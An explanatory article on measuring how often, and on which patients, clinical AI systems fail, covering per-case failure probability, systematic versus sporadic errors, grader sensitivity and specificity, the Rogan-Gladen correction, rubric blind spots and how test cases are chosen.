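# Estimating how often, and on which patients, clinical AI systems fail

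## Why one pass rate cannot describe how a clinical AI fails

Clinical AI systems take in information about a patient and produce something a clinician or the patient may act on, such as a diagnosis, a prescription warning, a consultation note or an X-ray reading. Many of the newer ones use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate each answer a word or so at a time, choosing each word partly at random. Hospitals, vendors and regulators test these systems before and during use, and usually summarise the results as a single percentage of acceptable outputs. Because that percentage is an average, it does not show whether the errors affect all patients occasionally or the same few patients every time, and these two situations call for different precautions.

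### The systems and their usual scores

Some language models review or advise on medication. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one could flag prescriptions that needed attention, using the coded general-practice records of 277 patients in north-west England. Doctronic, an American company, runs a chat-based system that takes a patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and a plan. Since January 2026, the system has also recommended renewals of existing prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. Other systems write consultation notes or read images. Systems known as agents work inside the patient record and place orders there.

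In the usual test, an evaluator collects cases. Each case is one input to the system, which may be a patient record, an image, a vignette or a question. Each output the system generates for a case is called a run, and the evaluator can run the same case as often as the budget allows. A grader (a clinician, a written rubric or another model) compares the output with a reference standard, which is the judgment or record used to decide whether an output is right or wrong. The pass rate is the share of all graded outputs that are acceptable. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators of clinical agents mostly calculate that share from one run per task.

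*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), by Doctronic's own researchers, is a typical example. It compared the Doctronic system's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits. A language model judged 496 of the 500 pairs compatible (99.2%, 95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.8%). Because each patient had only one encounter with the AI, we cannot tell whether the four mismatches were chance errors that a second attempt would have corrected or came from four patients whom the system would mishandle at every visit.

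### Two sources of chance

Chance affects the result of such a test in two ways. Another week's 500 visits would have brought different patients, some easier for the system and some harder. The system might also have given a different output if the same patient had been entered again word for word. Outputs can vary this way even when engineers configure a model to be deterministic. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work that traces part of this variation to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which changes with the number of requests the server handles together.

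The standard notation keeps the two apart. Let x stand for a case and p(x) for its per-case failure probability, the chance that one run on that case fails. The value of p(x) holds only for a fixed model version, fixed settings and instructions, and a fixed grader. Averaging p(x) over a stated population of patients gives the failure rate,

μ = E[p(x)],

and the pass rate observed in a random sample of those patients estimates 1 − μ. The failure distribution is the fuller description: how the values of p(x), together with the kinds and severity of failure, are spread over that population.

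Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies a textbook identity to such tests: total variance equals data variance (which case came up) plus prediction variance (which output came out). When every output either passes or fails, the identity becomes

μ(1 − μ) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

The left side depends only on μ, so a test with one run per case can estimate the total. But the pass rate contains no information about how that total divides between patients and outputs.

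### Two systems with the same pass rate

Suppose system A fails 1% of the time on every patient, so p(x) = 0.01 for all x. System B always fails on 1% of patients and never on the others, so p(x) is either 1 or 0. Both have μ = 0.01 and a pass rate of 99%, but all of the variance comes from the outputs in A and from the patients in B.

If we draw 1,000 patients at random and run each system once per patient, each patient drawn has a 1% chance of adding a failure in either test. The number of failures therefore follows the same binomial distribution for both systems, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3. Testing a million patients would estimate the 1% more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the two systems. A second, independent run on each patient can.

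| Expected result on 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One run each: failures | 10 | 10 |
| Two runs each: cases that fail both times | 0.1 | 10 |
| Two runs each: cases that fail exactly once | 19.8 | 0 |
| Two runs each: failed outputs out of 2,000 | 20 | 20 |

System A would produce an average of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 double failures, while system B would fail again on each of the ten or so affected patients. The overall failure rate is still 1% for both after the second run, so pooling all 2,000 outputs into one percentage hides the difference. One double failure would not prove much, since system A produces at least one in about 10% of such tests, but ten would effectively rule A out.

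Actual systems lie somewhere between A and B, and evaluators with several runs per case can estimate the spread of p(x), commonly with a beta-binomial model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports running 5,694 prompts from a general safety benchmark through a small language model, first five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. With a second model, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Some of the additional prompts may be grading errors, because the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of the responses checked. Even so, the stable average clearly did not mean that five runs had found the prompts at risk.

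On medical tests, too, a model's total score can stay nearly the same across runs while its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models*, an early evaluation on a radiation and cancer biology practice exam, GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 out of 335 on five attempts, but 21% to 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. Answers changed less in more recent work on narrower tasks. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of current Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 items. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports similar overall scores across three runs and agreement of 95.1% to 96.6% between pairs of runs on 408 individual classifications.

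Medication review on real records looks much less stable. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times per patient and scored each output from 0 to 1. Only 27 of 190 patients received highly consistent scores. When the system had flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but when it had not, it again raised no flag only 62.9% of the time. Its false alarms are therefore probably due in good part to chance, and a single run would have assigned them to patients more or less at random.

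### Systematic and sporadic failure

A sporadic failure occurs by chance in some runs of a case and is not linked to any particular kind of case. All of system A's failures are sporadic. A systematic failure recurs when the evaluator reruns the same case or runs another of the same kind. These two types of recurrence often occur together but do not have to.

Recurrence within a case means that p(x) is high for a particular patient. If a program has no randomness, such as an image classifier that always gives the same scan the same score, p(x) is 0 or 1 for every case, and each failure repeats until someone changes the program or the input. Language models can come close to this. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education* describes one model whose repeated runs on a surgical exam agreed perfectly, including the mistakes, and another whose scores varied between passing and failing.

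Recurrence across similar cases means that failures are concentrated among patients who share some feature, even if the model doesn't fail every time on any one of them. A model that fails on 30% of runs for everyone on dialysis and almost never for anyone else looks erratic on each patient, but its failures are quite predictable across the group. Normand and colleagues found several such patterns. Their system tended to read two prescriptions for the same drug as a mistake when the doctor had combined two tablet strengths on purpose, as with ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg for a daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. It also made errors on three patients taking Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, implying in one case that the product contained clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in the third that it was an opioid. An evaluator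 who looked only for identical wrong answers would have missed the connection, because the same drug triggered a different error each time.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. In one problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of a model's failures came from versions in which the water term of the ratio was 1, where the model tended to insert an unnecessary unit conversion. For clinical questions, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model repeats a mistake that clinicians have already confirmed when the same situation appears in a superficially different form, which is close to measuring recurrence across cases.

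This distinction affects harm because patients use these systems more than once. Suppose each patient has twelve monthly prescription renewals, with systems A and B as before. Under A, about 11% of patients have at least one failure in the year, and nearly always just one. Under B, 1% of patients have twelve failures and everyone else has none, so the total is the same. If the error is a missed drug interaction, a single miss under A has a fair chance of being corrected the following month, whereas B's patients keep taking the combination all year. If a single error can kill, A exposes far more people to that risk. Failures that recur across similar cases may also be unfair, because one group of patients may bear all of them. A specialist who treats that group will see a much higher failure rate than the published one.

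Different kinds of failure also need different methods of detection. Rerunning a case exposes sporadic failures, because the outputs disagree. It does not expose a failure that recurs on every run, and the consistent output may even reassure the evaluator. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent in small models, and warns that clinicians may mistake a consistent wrong answer for knowledge. Catching such a failure requires a reference standard from outside the system. Checking against another company's model is less reliable than it sounds, because models can make the same mistakes. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven image-reading models on difficult real cases, all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip film, and on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong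 option. Failures concentrated in one kind of patient also stay hidden if the test set contains few such patients, however many times the evaluator runs each case.

Running a system several times and taking the majority answer works well against sporadic failures but hardly at all against failures that recur on the same patients. With three runs, system A's failure rate would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, assuming the runs are independent and the answers are simple enough to vote on. System B's would stay at 1%. Kim and colleagues saw this in their arithmetic problems, where voting over more runs filtered out the incidental errors and left the remaining ones more concentrated on particular inputs. Switching off a model's randomness doesn't solve the problem either, because each case then gets the same answer every time, and some patients who would have had an occasional error will have it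 on every run.

Systematic failures often share a cause, which makes them easier to fix. *AusClinBench* classified 153 wrong answers and found that 66% gave a superseded Australian rule and 22% gave a rule from another country. In the same experiments, every model improved when it could search the web, reaching between 84% and 95% accuracy. Where no such remedy exists, a hospital that knows which patients are affected can at least avoid using the system for them.

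### Severity

Two systems with the same failure rate, and even the same spread of p(x), can do very different amounts of harm. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found clinically significant errors in 48, insignificant errors in 15, and no errors in the other 15. Counting only the clinically significant errors lowers the failure rate from 4.7% to about 3%.

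Normand and colleagues had a clinician grade 178 failures by the harm likely to result if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. About 48% would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because it advised stopping the heart drug verapamil immediately, without considering why the patient was taking it. The researchers caution that routine medication review may offer fewer chances for severe harm than emergency prescribing does, so these proportions may reflect the task more than the system. They also cite work on AI-written consultation notes in which invented content was far more likely to be clinically significant than omitted content. Two note-writing systems with the same number of errors could therefore pose quite different risks.

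### Case mix

A stratum is a group of cases defined by stated features, such as patients on dialysis, and a site's case mix is the share of its patients in each stratum. An overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in the strata, weighted by case mix, so it is specific to the population whose case mix was used. If a system fails on every dialysis patient and on nobody else, its failure rate is 1% at a site where 1% of patients are on dialysis and 40% at a kidney clinic where 40% are. An evaluator who knows the failure rate in each stratum can reweight the overall rate for another site using that site's case mix.

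Observed differences between strata are large enough for this to matter. In the NHS study, mean scores fell from 0.83 for patients on at most four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) reports critical safety issues in 12.2% of responses overall, with 2.3% in the simplest scenario and 23.1% in the most complex. Those two scenario figures are rough because the test comprised 90 responses to five scenarios, but the overall rate does not describe either scenario.

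Doctronic's 99.2% comes from urgent-care patients, but it has been used to support renewing long-term prescriptions. The urgent-care patients had a median age of 39, and their most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, although 53% had two or more chronic conditions. The company's renewal proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the figure as evidence of the system's accuracy, and state officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead. Over five months of actual renewals, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those the system recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription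 refill pilot program in Utah* gives 97% as the share that either a first or a second physician found appropriate. The gap from 99.2% cannot be attributed to case mix alone, because these physicians judged whether a renewal was justified on the information gathered, while the urgent-care grader judged whether two treatment plans were compatible.

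## Defining a failure and checking the graders

Every failure rate, including Doctronic's, depends on choices the evaluator makes before sampling any output: what counts as a failure, how to grade severity, whether to include omissions, and who judges. It also depends on how often the grader is wrong, because the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber real failures when those are rare.

### What to count

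An output may contain several errors, and a patient may receive several outputs. Normand and colleagues coded each failure separately, so their 178 failures came from 148 patients. Engineers can use the error count to fix the system, but evaluators need to count patients to see how many people are at risk. To estimate p(x), the evaluator needs one verdict per run. A workable rule is to count a run as failed if it contains at least one error at or above a stated severity. For an agent that acts in the patient record, the evaluator could also judge each order separately.

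The evaluator also has to decide what to do with unusable outputs, because leaving them out can make a system look safer than it is. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had a language model answer 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of questions styled on the American medical licensing exam. They excluded 98 empty answers and classed 121 (13.4%) of the other 902 as critical. Counting the empty answers as failures would raise the rate to 21.9%. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), 21 of 90 responses were left out of the clinicians' labels because they were cut off or impossible to judge. A disproportionate share of these came from the groups that both automated graders had called unsafe.

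Normand and colleagues adapted their harm grades from the World Health Organization's categories, which run from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) proposes five levels, from awkward wording at level 1 to false reassurance or an unsafe instruction at level 5. A second label gives the kind of failure: missed urgent escalation, unsafe remote dosing, unsafe reassurance at discharge, fabricated or overstated evidence, unsafe procedural detail, or a gap in the supporting sources. Separate labels make sense because the kind of failure suggests the remedy and the severity determines how urgent it is. The 44 published cases are less useful for testing graders because they are synthetic and were all reviewed by one clinician. None is below level 3, so they cannot show whether a grader would wrongly mark harmless wording as harmful.

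Moving the cut-off between grades can greatly change a failure rate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two language models graded facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and a clinician regraded 20 of them. The clinician agreed on 14 and never differed by more than one grade, but kept only three of the seven facts that the models had graded critical. An evaluator who counted only critical omissions would get quite different totals from the models' grades and the clinician's.

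Errors of omission, such as not ordering an urgent test, are harder to grade than errors of commission, such as recommending a dangerous drug, because they don't appear in the output. A grader can recognize an omission only by knowing what a good answer would have contained, so someone has to write that down before grading starts.

### How NOHARM scores potential harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts both kinds of error in the advice language models give to doctors. They selected 100 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. The consultations cover ten specialties, and the researchers changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. For each case, specialists also chose ten alterations, such as an extra item of medical history,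 that should not affect the advice. The original cases and their variants make up 1,100 tasks.

To list what an answer might contain, the researchers asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate actions in each case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a given dose. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 annotations. The ratings work as follows:

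| Rating | Meaning | Error if the answer gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should take this action | Omission: mild, moderate or severe |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain or equivocal | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not take this action | Commission: mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops by one grade. One language model extracts the actions from each free-text answer and matches them to the list, and another reviews the match. On 1,410 actions that physicians had also labelled, this automated grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The weighted kappa was 0.80, against 0.78 between physicians. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

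The main analysis covered 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and the lowest rate for an individual model was 2.9%. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The retrieval-based tools made the fewest errors as a group.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model they tested. This also puts the 24.6% in context, because recommending nothing means making every possible omission. In the other 63% of cases, no omission could count as severe, so a system could fail severely only by recommending something dangerous.

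All these figures describe potential harm. The scoring assumes that a doctor follows the answer exactly and adds nothing, and the researchers did not observe what happened to any patient. They caution against reading the rates as real-world event rates. The grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. The unanimity rule lowers the severe count, since an omission rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate.

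The doctor may also change the advice before it reaches the patient. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. Their plans scored higher when they had access to an AI assistant, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested.

The number of tasks overstates how much independent evidence the benchmark contains. Results for different versions of the same case were strongly correlated (intraclass correlation 0.5 to 0.85). At those values, 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. Wu and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole cases. A model that did badly on one version of a case also tended to do badly on the others, which suggests that much of the failure is systematic.

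### When guidelines are silent or experts disagree

The reference standard may be a later test result, a guideline or the judgment of clinicians. Many questions for a clinical AI have no later result to check against, and a guideline may not cover a patient with several interacting conditions. The evaluator must then rely on clinicians, who often disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians gave the same verdict on 74% of 50 answers, for a kappa of only 0.47. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians judged whether each answer matched the right evidence (kappa of 0.64 to 0.81) and whether it applied that evidence properly (0.48 to 0.69). They agreed less on the second judgment.

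A majority vote settles such disagreements but hides them. A unanimity rule, like the one in NOHARM, counts only the errors that nobody disputes. NOHARM also has an equivocal category and lets experts mark two actions as acceptable alternatives, so a system is not penalised for choosing one reasonable antibiotic over another. Evaluators should choose their rule before seeing the outputs. They can also record disputed outputs separately and calculate the failure rate twice, counting them first as failures and then as acceptable. Testing more cases won't close a large gap between the two rates.

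Even an agreed reference answer can be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) checked the reference answers in a set of 508 questions about writing database queries and estimated that 17.5% were defective. A clinical test with defective reference answers could likewise mark a correct answer as a failure.

### Grader error when failures are rare

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are real failures, a rate of 0.1%. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, here 90%. Its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 99%. (Papers on model graders often define the two the other way round, in terms of correct answers.) This looks like a good grader, but most of its flags are wrong:

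| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable outputs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of about 109 flags, or 8%, are real failures. Reporting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. The share of flags that are real follows from the standard formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for diagnostic tests. It is low here because acceptable outputs, the source of false flags, outnumber failures 999 to 1. Perfect sensitivity would add only one real failure to the flags, whereas raising specificity to 99.9% would remove about 90 false ones.

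In a clinical example from *Judge-dependent safety gains*, the main automated grader called 44% of 120 responses unsafe, while a majority of clinicians called 6.7% unsafe. The grader caught every response that the clinicians considered unsafe, but the clinicians agreed with only 15% of its flags.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gave a correction. Let f be the share of outputs flagged, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Since flags come from both real failures and acceptable outputs,

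f = Se × μ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − μ).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

μ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, f is 0.01089, so the estimate is 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001. This is the correct 0.1%.

The formula recovers the right answer because we supplied the right specificity. Suppose specificity is really 99.2% but the evaluator assumes 99%. The grader raises about 80 false flags and 9 true ones, f falls to 0.00889, and the corrected failure rate is −0.12%. If specificity is really 98.8%, the estimate becomes 0.32%, more than three times the true rate. An error of 0.2 percentage points in specificity would hardly matter if half the outputs failed, but here it is twice the failure rate we want to measure.

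Chance can also produce a negative estimate, even with the correct specificity. The number of flags has a standard deviation of about 10, and any count below 100 gives a negative estimate, which would happen in nearly one test in five.

Evaluators usually estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that clinicians have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, illustrate this with a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

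*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for model graders that includes this uncertainty, and a method for deciding which outputs to label. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from estimating the grader's specificity, so most labels should go to acceptable outputs. Even with 500 acceptable outputs labelled, a specificity estimate near 99% contributes a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, five times the failure rate in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 labels, five times the number of outputs under test.

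If evaluators cannot measure specificity that well, they can rule out impossible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses bounds on the grader's error rates instead of exact values. In the example, a flag rate of 1.09% and a sensitivity of 90% imply a specificity of at least 98.91%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.2%.

The correction also cannot recover failures when the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch where the grader had flagged none. A grader's accuracy may also change with the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On general biology questions,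 the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one model's calibration for both could reverse which one appeared better. A hospital comparing two products would therefore need clinician labels for each.

### Reviewing every flag and a sample of the rest

When failures are rare, it is safer to use the automated grader only for sorting. Clinicians review all 109 flagged outputs and find the 9 real failures among them. The grader's specificity then affects how much they have to read but no longer biases the result. They also review a random sample of the 9,891 unflagged outputs to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If they read n of these and find k failures, the estimated total is 9 + 9,891 × k/n.

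Suppose the evaluator reads 500 unflagged outputs and finds no failures. The estimated total is 9, close to the true 10. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged outputs is 3/500, or 0.6%. Across all 9,891 unflagged outputs, that would be about 59 missed failures. The evaluator can report that there were at least 9 failures and perhaps as many as 68, or between 0.09% and 0.68%.

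In the example, the grader missed only one failure, and a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it. If it does, the estimate rises from 9 to about 29. Clinicians would have to read roughly 2,600 unflagged outputs without finding a failure to bring the limit down to about 10 missed failures.

These limits assume that the sample is random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes them from what the labels alone establish. Without random sampling, the labels would not rule out a failure in any of the remaining 9,391 outputs, which nobody has read. Evaluators can still sample some groups more heavily, such as outputs in which the system expressed low confidence, if they choose randomly within each group and weight the results by group size. This works even if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated.

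*Certified Against Which Oracle?* used this kind of design to estimate how many of its reference answers were defective. Reviewers checked all 73 questions that an automated process had flagged and found defects in 40. They also checked 40 of the 130 questions that the process had examined but not flagged, and 40 of the 305 that it had never examined. Three quarters of the variance in the overall estimate came from the never-examined group, and more work on the flagged questions would not have reduced that variance.

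Clinicians also make errors, and these are scaled up in the same way. If the reviewer of the 500 unflagged outputs wrongly fails 1% of acceptable ones, that adds five false failures, which become about 99 when the sample is scaled up to all unflagged outputs. A second clinician should therefore independently check every apparent failure in the unflagged sample. Neither reviewer should know which outputs the grader flagged, since that could influence their verdicts.

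A grader's sensitivity is hard to measure because there are few real failures to test it on. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled both flagged and unflagged records to find more, but had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its estimates of sensitivity stayed imprecise. *Judge-dependent safety gains* chose 72 responses to difficult prompts without looking at the grader's verdicts. With one divergent rater excluded, the grader caught all seven unsafe responses, which is still compatible with a true sensitivity of about 59%.

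### Errors that rubrics miss

Another way to measure sensitivity is to plant known errors in acceptable outputs. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Rubrics Fail* to test rubrics, the lists of criteria that many medical benchmarks use for grading. They took a language model's answers to questions from three benchmarks and had a second model insert a single error into a copy of each answer. A third model then scored the original and altered answers separately against the benchmark's rubric.

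On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote for individual conversations, the original answer scored higher than the version with a planted error in 31% of 1,921 pairs. The two tied in 58%. The version with the error scored higher in the other 11%, so some of the 31% are probably noise as well. Ties were more common on LiveMedBench (77%) and on HealthBench Professional (89%), which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored the same as the safe version.

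Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, judged whether a sample of the planted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management. The table compares their judgments with the HealthBench scores. It omits a thirteenth type of error, failure to seek information, which had only six pairs.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | Altered answer scored higher |
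|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advice to wait when care is needed) | 100% | 73% | 4% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 6% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 5% |
| Over-triage (needless urgency) | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 13% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 12% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 14% |
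| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 16% | 12% |

The results for dose and threshold errors are the most worrying. Every review said that these errors could change care, yet the rubrics could not reliably distinguish the altered answers from the originals. This happens because rubric writers list in advance what a good answer should contain, and a criterion catches an error only if it mentions the fact that is wrong. Rubric writers can easily anticipate that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but they can't list every wrong dose that a model might give. Farrow and colleagues found similar patterns with two other grading models, so a stronger grader alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

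They tried two remedies on HealthBench. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after the grading model's training data ended. They also tried breaking each answer into separate claims and searching for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those may be real errors, since nobody had checked the originals, but clinicians would have a lot of flags to review.

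Planted errors may differ from the ones a system makes on its own, so an evaluator cannot use these percentages as sensitivities in the Rogan-Gladen formula. But they do show that a single sensitivity figure can be misleading, because a grader calibrated mostly on under-triage could seem excellent and still miss most dosing errors. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a model grader matched the majority of three physicians on 96% of 79 answers overall, but its agreement on the type of error was only 83% for omissions and 73% for invented content.

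Graders also need the right information. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of error in the work of agents that use patient records. Model graders needed to see what the record system had returned, because some errors were not visible in the final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning added little, and models specialised in medicine did not necessarily grade better. The study recommends combining model graders with fixed rules and other checks.

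### Juries of models

Using several models as graders may reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had five models score 2,849 answers to medical exam and research questions. Each model gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm: informational, social, psychological, autonomy, economic, privacy and epistemic. They took the median of the five scores for each kind and labeled an answer critical if any median reached 0.4. By this rule, 13.4% of the MedQA answers were critical, compared with 9.0% and 2.9% on two other question sets. Most critical labels came from informational harm, such as factual errors and incomplete clinical information.

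The jurors scored harm very differently. One gave social harm about twice the jury's average score, while another, a model specialised in programming, gave informational harm only 0.4 times the average. The most lenient juror had also written all the answers. Taking the median limits the effect of one or two such jurors, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share, such as the fracture every model missed in *ClinEdge*.

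The 13.4% is not a reliable estimate of the clinical failure rate. No physician labelled the answers, so the jury's sensitivity and specificity are unknown, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that their worked example of a critical answer may be a false positive. The threshold is also questionable, because the jurors' instructions defined scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "acceptable", but the system treats a median of 0.4 as critical.

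In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models scored within one point of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating, while clinicians scored within one point of one another 63% to 93% of the time. The jury and the clinicians agreed least on clinical safety. When they differed, the jury tended to be stricter. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians. Agreement among models therefore doesn't establish that they are right, and they can be too strict or too lenient.

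Rubrics and juries can replace much of the routine reading. A rubric can check thousands of outputs for requirements that clinicians specified in advance, and a jury can rank outputs so that clinicians see the most suspicious ones first. Clinicians are still needed to judge which flagged outputs are real failures and how severe the errors are, and to estimate how many failures remain among the unflagged outputs.

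## Choosing the test cases and how many are needed

Even a perfect grader can only find failures in the cases it receives. Whether the measured failure rate applies to patients depends on the sampling frame, the list from which the evaluator draws cases. For a system that renews prescriptions, the frame might be every adult who asked a clinic for a renewal last year. The evaluator also has to decide how many cases to draw, and ruling out rare failures can take thousands.

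### Four sources of cases

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive or randomly drawn patient records | The failure rate among patients in the frame | Few patients from rare groups, and no ready-made answers |
| Curated hard cases | Whether the system copes with known difficulties | The evaluator decides how common the difficulties are |
| Synthetic vignettes | How the output changes when one detail changes | Tidier than real records |
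| Adversarial prompts | That a particular failure can happen | The search keeps going until something fails |

Only patient records directly give a failure rate for a real population, because they contain cases in the proportions in which patients arrive. With other sources, the evaluator has to assume something about how the test cases relate to patients, and the estimate can depend heavily on that assumption. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a system that fails only on inputs that are common in use but nearly absent from the test. A test with no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

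Only 5% of studies of medical language models used real patient records, according to a review cited by Normand and colleagues. Getting access takes time and approvals, and the records often don't contain the right answer. In the NHS data, doctors changed patients' medication within three months of a review at almost the same rate whether the review had found a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%). The researchers therefore couldn't use the record as a reference standard and had a clinician judge every case.

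Real records can also give a biased sample. Normand and colleagues dropped 23 of 300 patients because of poor data quality. If the system does worse on messy records, testing it on the remaining 277 patients makes it look better than it is. Consecutive patients from a single winter month would include too many influenza cases, so a random sample from a whole year is usually better.

A model's score on curated cases depends heavily on which cases the curator chose. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested models on how urgently patients needed care, using cases from several sources. Mean accuracy was 79% on one set of patient messages and 61% on another set taken from Reddit posts. Emergencies made up most of the first set, and the models classified emergencies relatively well. Neither figure would apply to a clinic with a different mix of urgent and routine messages. Curated cases are still the quickest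 way to check for a known weakness, such as missing a second fracture on an X-ray.

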